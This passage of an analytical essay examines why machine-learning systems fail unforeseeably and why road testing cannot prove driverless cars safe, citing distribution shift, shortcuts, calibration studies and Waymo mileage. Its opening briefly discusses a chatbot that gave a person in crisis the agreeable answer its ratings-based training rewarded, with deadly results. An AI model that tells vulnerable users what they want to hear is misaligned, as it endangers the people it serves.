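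The chatbot's answer succeeded by the training signal, and arguably by what the man wanted to hear. But what he wanted to hear is a poor test, since a person in crisis may welcome something that would horrify him a week later. Amodei and colleagues used the designer's intention. Raji and Dobbe quote their definition, under which an accident happens when a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally specified, and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The chatbot's answer fits this definition because the company wanted a helpful assistant but specified that goal wrongly, using ratings as a stand-in for helpfulness, much as the hospital software used cost as a stand-in for illness.

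The word "unexpected" is a problem, however, because a company that has read reports of such conversations can expect more of them. If it changes nothing because agreeable chatbots keep their customers, it has accepted the deaths for the sake of business. Raji and Dobbe also object that judging a system by its designer's intention leaves out everyone else it affects, and they want those people to have a say in what safety requires.

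They are right about who should set the requirements. But the wishes of everyone affected can't determine what counts as a failure, because a missile that hits the person its operators aimed at has worked as intended, whatever the victim wanted. For the six premises, the best test is whether the people who built or used the system meant to cause the harm. If they didn't, the harm counts as a failure even when the model did what its training rewarded. By this test the chatbot failed, and a repeat would also be a failure, even though the company would by then know about the problem. That knowledge affects how much blame the company deserves.

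### Missing safeguards or faulty AI

Raji and Dobbe's larger objection is that deaths like Herzberg's do not really come from the AI. They pair her case with the 2016 death of a Tesla driver near Williston, Florida, whose car's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Both products were in effect on public trial, so everyone should have expected the software to fail. On their reading, investigators blamed inadequate safety measures, including, in the Tesla case, a poor method of checking through the steering wheel that the driver was paying attention.

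On Tempe they overstate the official finding a little, since the board named Uber's safety culture as the source of the contributing factors, not as part of the probable cause. Their objection still holds up well, because the Volvo's own braking would probably have saved Herzberg. But better software would probably have saved her too. Uber told investigators that its revised version would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). When either of two changes would have prevented a death, it makes little sense to blame the lack of only one. Leveson and Turner saw the opposite mistake in the Therac case, which was to blame software error alone. That explanation leaves perfect software, which is impossible, or no software as the only remedies.

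The objection does change what the Tempe crash is evidence for. The crash gives little support to the third premise, that learned systems fail in ways their makers cannot foresee. Uber had foreseen jaywalkers and used motorised dummies to train its operators, who routinely met real ones. The crash is better evidence for the sixth premise, that known safeguards leave some risk, because it shows that companies can remove safeguards or leave them unused. Uber filmed its operators and in less than a year had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, nine of whom it dismissed. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the recordings of the woman who was driving that night.

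## Why machine-learning systems fail in ways their makers do not foresee

The Tempe crash supports the third premise, but better support comes from the way models learn and from experiments in which researchers change a model's inputs and record its errors.

The National Academies committee concludes that a specification made of training data will always be incomplete, because the examples can never cover every case. A colour picture of only 224 by 224 pixels can take about 10^362,000 different forms. Nearly all of those are noise, but the ones that look like a street are still far too many to collect. The gaps have to be filled by assuming smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an output between theirs. This is often reasonable, and a model trained on cyclists 10 and 20 metres away will probably recognise one at 15. But the assumption can fail between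 the examples, where a slight change to a picture may flip the label. For inputs outside the range of the examples, it doesn't help, because the model still produces an output and nothing in the data constrains it.

### When the cases in use differ from the training data

Let P be the training distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different cases turn up in the process that produced the training data. Let Q be the deployment distribution, the same thing for cases in real use. Write x for an input, y for the correct output and f for the model, and let the loss L be 1 when f(x) is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error under each distribution is the average loss:

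R(P) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

R(Q) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from Q

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of cases a system is trained on and the distribution of cases it is used on. Training lowers the system's error on a sample from the first distribution, and a test on fresh cases from that distribution gives a good estimate of its average error on such cases. The makers can infer little from either about its average error in use unless they know how the two distributions differ.

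The committee describes three causes. The first is training data that covers too few of the conditions in which the system will work. A model trained on clear pictures of stop signs has trouble with signs in harsh conditions, and a robot's success at grasping objects dropped sharply when researchers changed the scene or the shape of its gripper. The second is a mismatch between simulation and reality. Makers often simulate rare and dangerous events because real recordings are hard to get, so any errors in the simulator affect the cases that matter most. The third is a change in the mix of cases between training and use, as when a company trains an imaging system at a university hospital and then sells it to one that treats mostly military veterans.

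A model's overall error rate can rise sharply when the mix of cases changes, even if no new kind of case appears. If a model gets 1 percent of common cases and 30 percent of rare ones wrong, and rare cases are 1 percent of the total, its overall error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%. If rare cases are 20 percent of the total, the same model's error rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, more than five times as high.

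Training tends to produce models like this one because an algorithm that minimises the average error can often reduce it more by improving on common cases than on rare ones. At the original mix, halving the error on common cases would lower the overall error by about 0.5 percentage points, while getting every rare case right would lower it by only 0.3. Engineers can counter this by giving dangerous errors more weight or by setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario. If they had measured the two error rates separately and known the new hospital's mix of patients, they could have predicted the 6.8 percent. A changed mix is therefore the most foreseeable kind of shift, provided that somebody has thought to treat the rare cases as a group.

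### Shortcuts

Sometimes nobody would think of the group of cases on which a system fails. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Snow presumably did go with bears in the training pictures, so the rule would have worked both on those and on test pictures from the same collection. An ordinary accuracy test therefore does not expose the problem.

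*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on an easily available cue that does not represent the intended relation, so that the model fails when the cue is missing, reversed or different in a new place. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists medical examples, including chest drains and side markers in X-rays, surgical pen marks on skin and the make of the scanner. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung. A model that relied on the tube to detect a collapsed lung would do well on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and badly on those who still needed a diagnosis.

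Engineers can often remove a shortcut once they suspect it. A researcher working with UNI, a model for microscope slides of tissue, adjusted its internal features so that they no longer revealed which hospital a slide came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the score for detecting disease fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. The original features revealed the hospital, but that doesn't prove the model was using it as a shortcut. Neural networks can also use cues that people can't see, and these are harder to deal with.

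Newer models have a related weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair had a normal picture and one with an altered number of some feature, such as a rabbit with four ears. When asked to count the feature in question, the models averaged 91.6 percent accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones, where 77 percent of their errors gave the usual number. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent, though each of their answers was a majority vote of 25 annotators, which hides individual mistakes.

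The models did worst when a part was missing. They gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. That would be a serious flaw in a system used to inspect for missing bolts. Warning the models that some pictures might be altered raised their accuracy only to 53.8 percent, and turning on step-by-step reasoning in four of them added about four points. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, ran with reasoning off, and neither is its maker's strongest, so the best systems may well do better.

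### Small changes with large effects

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually in a way that would not fool a person. Attackers with access to an image model can compute how to change each pixel to push the output towards an error. Each change is too small to see, but thousands of them together can cause the error. Putting stickers on a stop sign is a cruder method. When the committee wrote, the best image models on RobustBench, a standard test of defences, did not get much more than 70 percent of pictures right under attack. Researchers can prove that a model resists some narrow classes of attack, but the methods don't work for large networks.

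Ordinary wear and bad processing can have similar effects without an attacker. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models from four families on pictures distorted in 133 ways. Most of the mild distortions lowered a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. However, a light "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average, while drastically darkening the picture lowered it by 1.6. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10 points, and the worst distortions, such as clumsy enlargement, lowered it by up to 34.

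A light glass blur harmed the models' performance more than a heavy one. This finding matters most for foresight because it means engineers can't test these models under the heaviest distortion and trust them with anything lighter, as they can with a bridge, where one that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. The test used open models with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which were weaker than the leading commercial models, but companies do build products on models of this size.

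Changing the wording of a text can affect an AI system as much as blurring an image. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians at recommending patient care. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the physicians' consensus in 91.7 percent of cases, slightly more often than individual clinicians (90.5 percent). When researchers rewrote the patients' messages in more colourful language, its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, a much larger drop than the clinicians'. The test included only cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewriting, so the new wording shouldn't have changed the answer.

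Some failures occur without any change to the input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. They ran every task five times with the same instructions, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. A single success therefore gives the maker of such an agent little evidence that it will succeed on the next attempt.

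### Things the model has never met

Roads and hospitals are what the committee calls open worlds, where new things, such as a new kind of vehicle or a new disease, keep appearing even under the conditions the makers designed the system for. "Machine learning systems tend to fail when they encounter novelty," says Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025).

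Training rewards a model for learning the features it needs to separate the categories in its data, but not for learning others. A model that can tell cars from bicycles by width alone would represent a horse-drawn cart as wide as a car the same way it represents a car, even though the horse could bolt. Software that checks for unfamiliar inputs may miss the cart for the same reason. Developers usually respond by training on data that are as varied as possible, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every respect that will matter.

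Makers also can't test for this properly in advance, because they can't collect a representative sample of things that nobody has met yet. If they find an unfamiliar vehicle, they normally add it to the training data, so it is no longer unfamiliar. The committee therefore states that the validity of a learned component rests on assumptions that engineers can't check before deployment. This is the best argument for the third premise, because it depends on what novelty is rather than on the weaknesses of current models.

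Unfamiliar situations need not be deadly. A sensible driver who sees something strange slows down, and a self-driving car can do the same, but only if its software detects that its predictions are uncertain.

### Confident errors

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a car's software puts a 99 percent probability on a pedestrian heading for one of three places, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99 times in 100. Good calibration would make most of the failures above less dangerous, because the system could brake or ask for help when its confidence was low, instead of making a confident error without warning.

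Recent measurements of calibration vary a great deal, even for the same model. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared models' average stated confidence with their accuracy. Most models in its June group were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but the gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, was 0.1 points. On a question-answering test in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98 percent, but its accuracy was about 82 percent.

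The gap was far wider in open mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to solve. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average estimate was 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3 percent. Nine new results are impressive. Picking the problems with the highest estimates tends to select overestimates, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points.

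About 71 percent of the time, a problem the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed. That helps a mathematician decide where to start, but it would not help a hospital that sends a case to a doctor only when the model's confidence falls below, say, 60 percent, because that rule depends on the confidence figure itself being accurate.

These differences probably arise because calibration is also subject to distribution shift. Makers adjust a model's probabilities on one set of cases, and the adjustment holds for similar cases. Calibration on spotting fake portraits is therefore poor evidence about calibration on chest X-rays.

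Some models are much better calibrated than others. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify the author of a text. Only 0.3 percent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80 percent or more, compared with 5.1 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's model had an average confidence of 43 percent but was right only 5 percent of the time. According to *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the larger model in each generation was better calibrated than its smaller sibling, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The worst calibrated model in that study was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's more recent models. A company that chooses a small, cheap model for its product can't assume that it is as well calibrated as the larger one.

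### Whether larger models and more varied data are the cure

There is a good deal of evidence that such failures are becoming less common as models grow and their training data become more varied. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 36 image models mislabelled pictures that they had labelled correctly before the pictures were altered in six ways, including colour changes, geometric masks and artistic styles. On average, the failure rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters and 3.2 points lower for models with ten times as much data. Larger models are usually trained on more data too, and when the researchers separated the two effects, nearly all the gain came from size.

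If extended, the study's fitted line reaches zero failures at about 35 billion parameters. But the largest model tested had about 3 billion, and a failure rate can't go below zero, so the line must flatten somewhere. A car would be far more dangerous if the line flattened at one failure in a hundred than at one in a billion, and the data don't show where it will. The study's best model still failed on 10.3 percent of the altered pictures. It was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many.

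Other results show less benefit from larger models. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also found larger image classifiers more robust, but partly because they were more accurate to begin with. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), making ordinary classifiers bigger did not improve their accuracy on tissue slides from new hospitals or on birds photographed against misleading backgrounds. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compared four sizes of one vision-language model. Adding text on top of a picture changed the smallest model's answer in 25 percent of cases and the larger models' answers in 38 to 49 percent.

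Varied training data help, apparently by covering more cases in advance. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from pictures and captions on the web, became famous for recognising objects in sketches and paintings as well as in photographs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found at least 16 million sketches, paintings and similar images in a standard training set of about 200 million web pictures (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). When they trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. Much of its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles came from having seen those styles in training.

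A hospital has no reason to care whether a model handles an odd scan because it generalises well or because its training data contained similar scans. Training on more kinds of cases is therefore a real remedy, and much progress probably comes from it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reported that leading models counted the legs correctly in only about 2 percent of pictures of animals with an extra leg. Newer models tested by Alzahrani and colleagues got about half of that study's altered pictures right, and although the two tests differ, that looks like a large improvement. But somebody has to know which cases to collect, and examples of some cases are scarce. For instance, the web holds many more paintings than recordings of the seconds before a crash.

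The trend over time only partly supports the objection. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. Calibration improved noticeably, and the most recent models broke rules less often. But consistency from run to run barely improved, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The tasks involved web research and customer service, so the results may not apply to cars, whose tasks are usually much narrower.

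Makers do now know the kinds of failure to expect. They can be fairly sure that a new model for X-rays will have learned some shortcut, and they can look for the usual ones. For a warehouse robot in fairly predictable surroundings, a list of scenarios may cover nearly everything. A list won't do that for public roads, and larger models don't change this. Larger models may make failures rarer without making the remaining ones easier to predict, and rarer failures also give makers fewer examples to learn from.

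## Why testing cannot show that deadly failures are rare enough

Makers who can't foresee every failure could still drive their cars for a long time and compare the number of deaths with the human benchmark. But road deaths are so rare per mile that a car has to travel an enormous distance before a record without deaths is good evidence of safety.

### How far is far enough

Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that F never changes and that one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. A clean record over n miles is good evidence that the true rate is below F if a car with rate F would probably have killed somebody by then. The confidence level C puts a number on "probably". At 95 percent confidence, a car with rate F would have had only a 5 percent chance of getting that far without a death:

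(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

For very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95 percent confidence n is roughly 3/F. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million uses without one.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

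Even a good car could easily fail this test. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, so it would pass only about 22 percent of the time. A car ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. A test that allows for some deaths is fairer but much longer. The relative uncertainty of a death count shrinks with its square root, so estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

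Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for injuries and for crashes of any kind, which are far more common than deaths. All the distances below are for 95 percent confidence, and the last row also requires an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement.

| What the driving must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
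| The rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 percent better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance needed grows quickly as the car's safety gets closer to a human driver's. For a car that is 10 percent safer, the same formula gives about 51 billion miles. RAND's model of early release assumed that cars would go on sale at that margin, so no company could have shown by test driving that its car qualified.

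The figure of a hundred cars looks arbitrary, since a larger fleet would cover the distance sooner. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but putting that many cars on public roads would amount to releasing them before the test was done. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that judging a car before its release is a different question from judging a fleet already in use. He compared cars to airliners. Most types of airliner have had few accidents, but a regulator certifying a new type has to decide whether it is one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before anyone fixes the design.

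### The same limit in aviation

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, examined this problem in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure, and even 10,000 copies running together would take about 114 years. They noted that a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the rate.

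*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends requirements this strict. If a critical system fails catastrophically once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. Cars are an easier case because, at 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving on American roads is roughly 2,700 times the hourly failure rate in Butler and Finelli's example.

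Testers normally fix the faults they find, and they can plot the improvement and extrapolate from it. Butler and Finelli did this with data from six programs. The trend lines implied that the last fault the testers had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain cause failures less and less often. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other evidence should expect a 50% chance of a failure in the next period of the same length.

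Hardware engineers get around such limits by duplicating parts, and some software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams write the same program. Suppose three teams each write a version that errs once in a million runs, and the aircraft follows the majority. If the errors are independent, at least two versions err together in about 3 × (1/1,000,000)² of runs, or three in a trillion. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours, and each version needs only enough testing to detect an error rate of one in a million.

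That gain depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07 percent of them. If failures were independent, two typical versions would have failed together about once in two million inputs, but the versions failed together far more often.

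Separately written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs, partly because programmers make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Two pedestrian detectors trained on different photographs may both struggle with a person in dark clothes against low sun.

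Engineers also cannot establish by experiment that separate versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was more than 300 times safer than it is. Redundancy is still worth having, because separate versions do fail less often than a single one, according to Littlewood and Strigini. But it is a mistake to multiply the versions' failure probabilities as if their failures were independent.

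### What Waymo's mileage shows about deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. At NHTSA's 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 2.98 deaths over the same distance, and the chance of no deaths would be 5.1 percent. So even if nobody had died in any crash involving one of these cars, we could be only 94.9 percent confident that their death rate is below the national rate, just short of the usual 95.

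The shortfall of a million miles hardly matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) records a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and at that pace the fleet would have made up the shortfall in about two days. But a single death would raise the required distance to about 430 million miles.

The benchmark is also uncertain, partly because it changes over time. The American rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), and a record with no deaths would have to reach 294 million miles to show a lower rate. The national rate also includes freeways, where Waymo has driven little, as well as rural roads and motorcycles. Leaving out freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than most roads, would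 raise the benchmark, while leaving out fast rural roads would lower it.

The national death rate and a tally of deaths in crashes involving a Waymo also measure different things. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. The national rate is calculated the first way and the Waymo tally the second. This difference alone would make the fair benchmark for Waymo somewhat higher than the national rate, so "about three deaths" is only a rough figure.

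Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison of deaths, so it groups them with serious injuries. It has ample mileage to compare more common harms. The company reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and by Kalra and Paddock's figures, 161 million miles would be enough to detect a difference of only 20 percent.

The mileage is also enough to detect cars that are much deadlier than human drivers. Cars three times as deadly would have caused about nine deaths by now, and the chance of two or fewer would be under 1 percent. But this evidence comes only after people have died. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause about three deaths on average over the 275 million miles.

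### Simulation

A simulator can run billions of miles without hurting anyone, and it can skip the uneventful ones. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and the car hits one such child in a hundred. That is one collision per 100 million miles, far too rare to measure on the road. An engineer could instead simulate that moment 10,000 times, see about 100 collisions, and multiply the collision rate by the known frequency of children running out.

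The estimate is accurate only if that frequency is accurate and the simulated child, street and sensors closely match real ones. It also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however dangerous that situation is on a real road. Unforeseen situations are the main worry with learned systems, so simulation is weakest at measuring the dangers a maker most needs to know about.

Simulation is better at showing that a car is unsafe than at showing that it is safe enough. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Even an imperfect simulator can reveal a problem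 that large, but showing that a car kills less than once in 100 million miles requires a simulator that models very rare events accurately.

Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would prevent many crashes caused by human error. But crashes caused by people don't include the mistakes that only a machine would make, such as the Uber car discarding a pedestrian's path each time it reclassified her.

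For some systems, replaying recorded cases works much better. Butler and Finelli's own formula gives feasible test times for a system that makes few decisions, if each one can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing is enough to check their one-in-a-billion requirement. A program that reads scans is closer to this case than a car is, because a hospital can feed it years of stored scans in a few days, if somebody knows the correct readings.

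Medicine also tends to tolerate higher failure rates. If a hospital would accept one fatal miss per 10,000 patients, then by the rule of 3/F a trial would need 30,000 patients with no fatal misses. The Swedish breast-screening trial had 106,000 women. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger for cars and aircraft than for many medical tools, though a medical trial provides evidence only about patients like those who took part.

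### Minor crashes and near misses

Another way around the limit is to count something more common than deaths. In 2013 American drivers had about 70 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death. If these ratios were the same for driverless cars, a fall in injuries would imply the same percentage fall in deaths, and Waymo would already have enough data to tell whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

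Driverless cars could easily have a different ratio of deaths to minor crashes than human drivers do. Human crashes come from drink, speed and distraction. A driverless car eliminates drunk driving but might still, very rarely, fail to detect a pedestrian and hit her at full speed. Such a car could have few minor crashes but a disproportionate number of deaths. There is some sign that the mix of crashes has changed, since Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96 percent below the human benchmark but its front-to-rear ones are only 48 percent below. Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general, which is reassuring. It seems reasonable to expect fewer deaths from these figures, but how many fewer is still a guess.

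Near misses are harder to use because someone has to decide what counts as one. Companies that test with a person at the wheel often report how many times that person took over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that extending the trend in takeovers is useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. A company can reduce takeovers without making its software safer, by choosing easier streets or telling its operators to wait longer before taking over.

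Poor records can also mislead safety assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail either by braking when there is no danger or by missing a real one. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously can still end up dangerously optimistic.

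### Starting with other evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage, but its makers know a good deal about it before it reaches a public road. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use that knowledge to set an initial degree of belief in the car's safety, then adjust it as the miles accumulate.

Zhao and colleagues considered an assessor who is 90 percent sure, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To be cautious, they assumed that if the assessor is wrong, the car is barely worse than human drivers, which is the hardest case to detect.

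An assessor who starts out 90 percent sure that the car is good puts the odds at 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. A good car, 100 times safer than human drivers, has about a 99 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a bad car, slightly worse than human drivers, has about a 47 percent chance. A record without deaths over that distance is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car is good, which raises the odds to 19 to 1. This assessor needs only a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock required. An assessor who starts out only 10 percent sure needs 476 million miles without a death.

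The conclusion now depends mostly on the 90 percent confidence, which itself needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, built without machine learning so that engineers can verify it by ordinary methods. That may be the best available answer. For the parts that do use machine learning, they say that most of the established ways of gaining such confidence don't work.

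A good track record with earlier products doesn't provide much evidence either. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and there is no other evidence about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is 11 in 12, or about 92 percent. That would be enough confidence to start from, but no company has already built ten driverless car models that are each known to be 100 times safer than human drivers.

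### Whether an update resets the count

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but companies change their software often. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few miles in each group.

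Pooling data from successive releases is a sound way to estimate how many injuries Waymo's service has caused or prevented so far. It is weaker evidence about the next release, which Waymo checks separately by other means before deploying it. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that mileage, a release five times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 40 percent chance of going a month without a death.

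Total resets seem too strict, though, because a new version usually shares most of its design with the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an assessor can carry over from an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death:

- If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles.
- If the assessor is 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million.
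- If the assessor is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million.

The last figure is higher than the old version's 69 million miles because the old version's calculation started from 90 percent confidence that it was 100 times safer than people, whereas the new version's starts only from the belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. The new version's calculation also applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

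Assessors cannot easily tell how much confidence to place in a change. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate, and that for some large programs a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) uses a system's operating record from before a change to predict its reliability afterwards, by assuming some confidence that the system has no faults. That assumption is plausible for a small, simple program but hard to believe for a model that detects pedestrians. Retraining can also change how a learned component behaves in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining.

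### Ordinary software faces the same limit

Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were all writing about programs that people wrote by hand, and the formula does not refer to machine learning. An obvious objection is that premise 4 would therefore also cast doubt on ordinary software that there is good reason to trust. Airliners have relied on software for decades, and flying is extremely safe, even though nobody ran any of that software for 10 billion hours first.

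The objection is right about the mathematics, and a lack of proof that a system is safe does not mean it is dangerous. But aviation regulators did not rely on testing to show that software was safe enough. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the certification guidelines for airliners set no numerical limit on software errors, because their drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. The guidelines called for good engineering practice and documentation instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, the lowest failure rate designers could assume for safety software was one in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have separate protection.

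Engineers could also gain confidence without counting failures, by keeping the design simple, making only small changes to one that had worked, and checking the code against a written specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even this evidence fell well short of what was required. A learned component has no specification to check against, and its behaviour can change sharply between two similar inputs, so its makers have less of this evidence and must rely more on testing.

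A short driving test is better evidence about a teenager than about a machine, because the examiner knows how millions of earlier teenagers have driven and can expect this one to be roughly like them. Littlewood and Strigini observed that this kind of inference works only when the new case closely resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

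## Failure rates of driverless cars

The best-measured evidence on premise 5, that deployed systems have failed and harmed people, comes from Waymo, because it publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. Its 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026 were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

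| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row depends on very few crashes. The percentages imply three serious crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report, so the count could rise to four or five. Even six would be about 90 percent below the human benchmark.

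### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo bases its benchmark on police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, and it excludes freeways because its taxis have driven too little on them for a comparison. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights each district by how much its taxis drive there.

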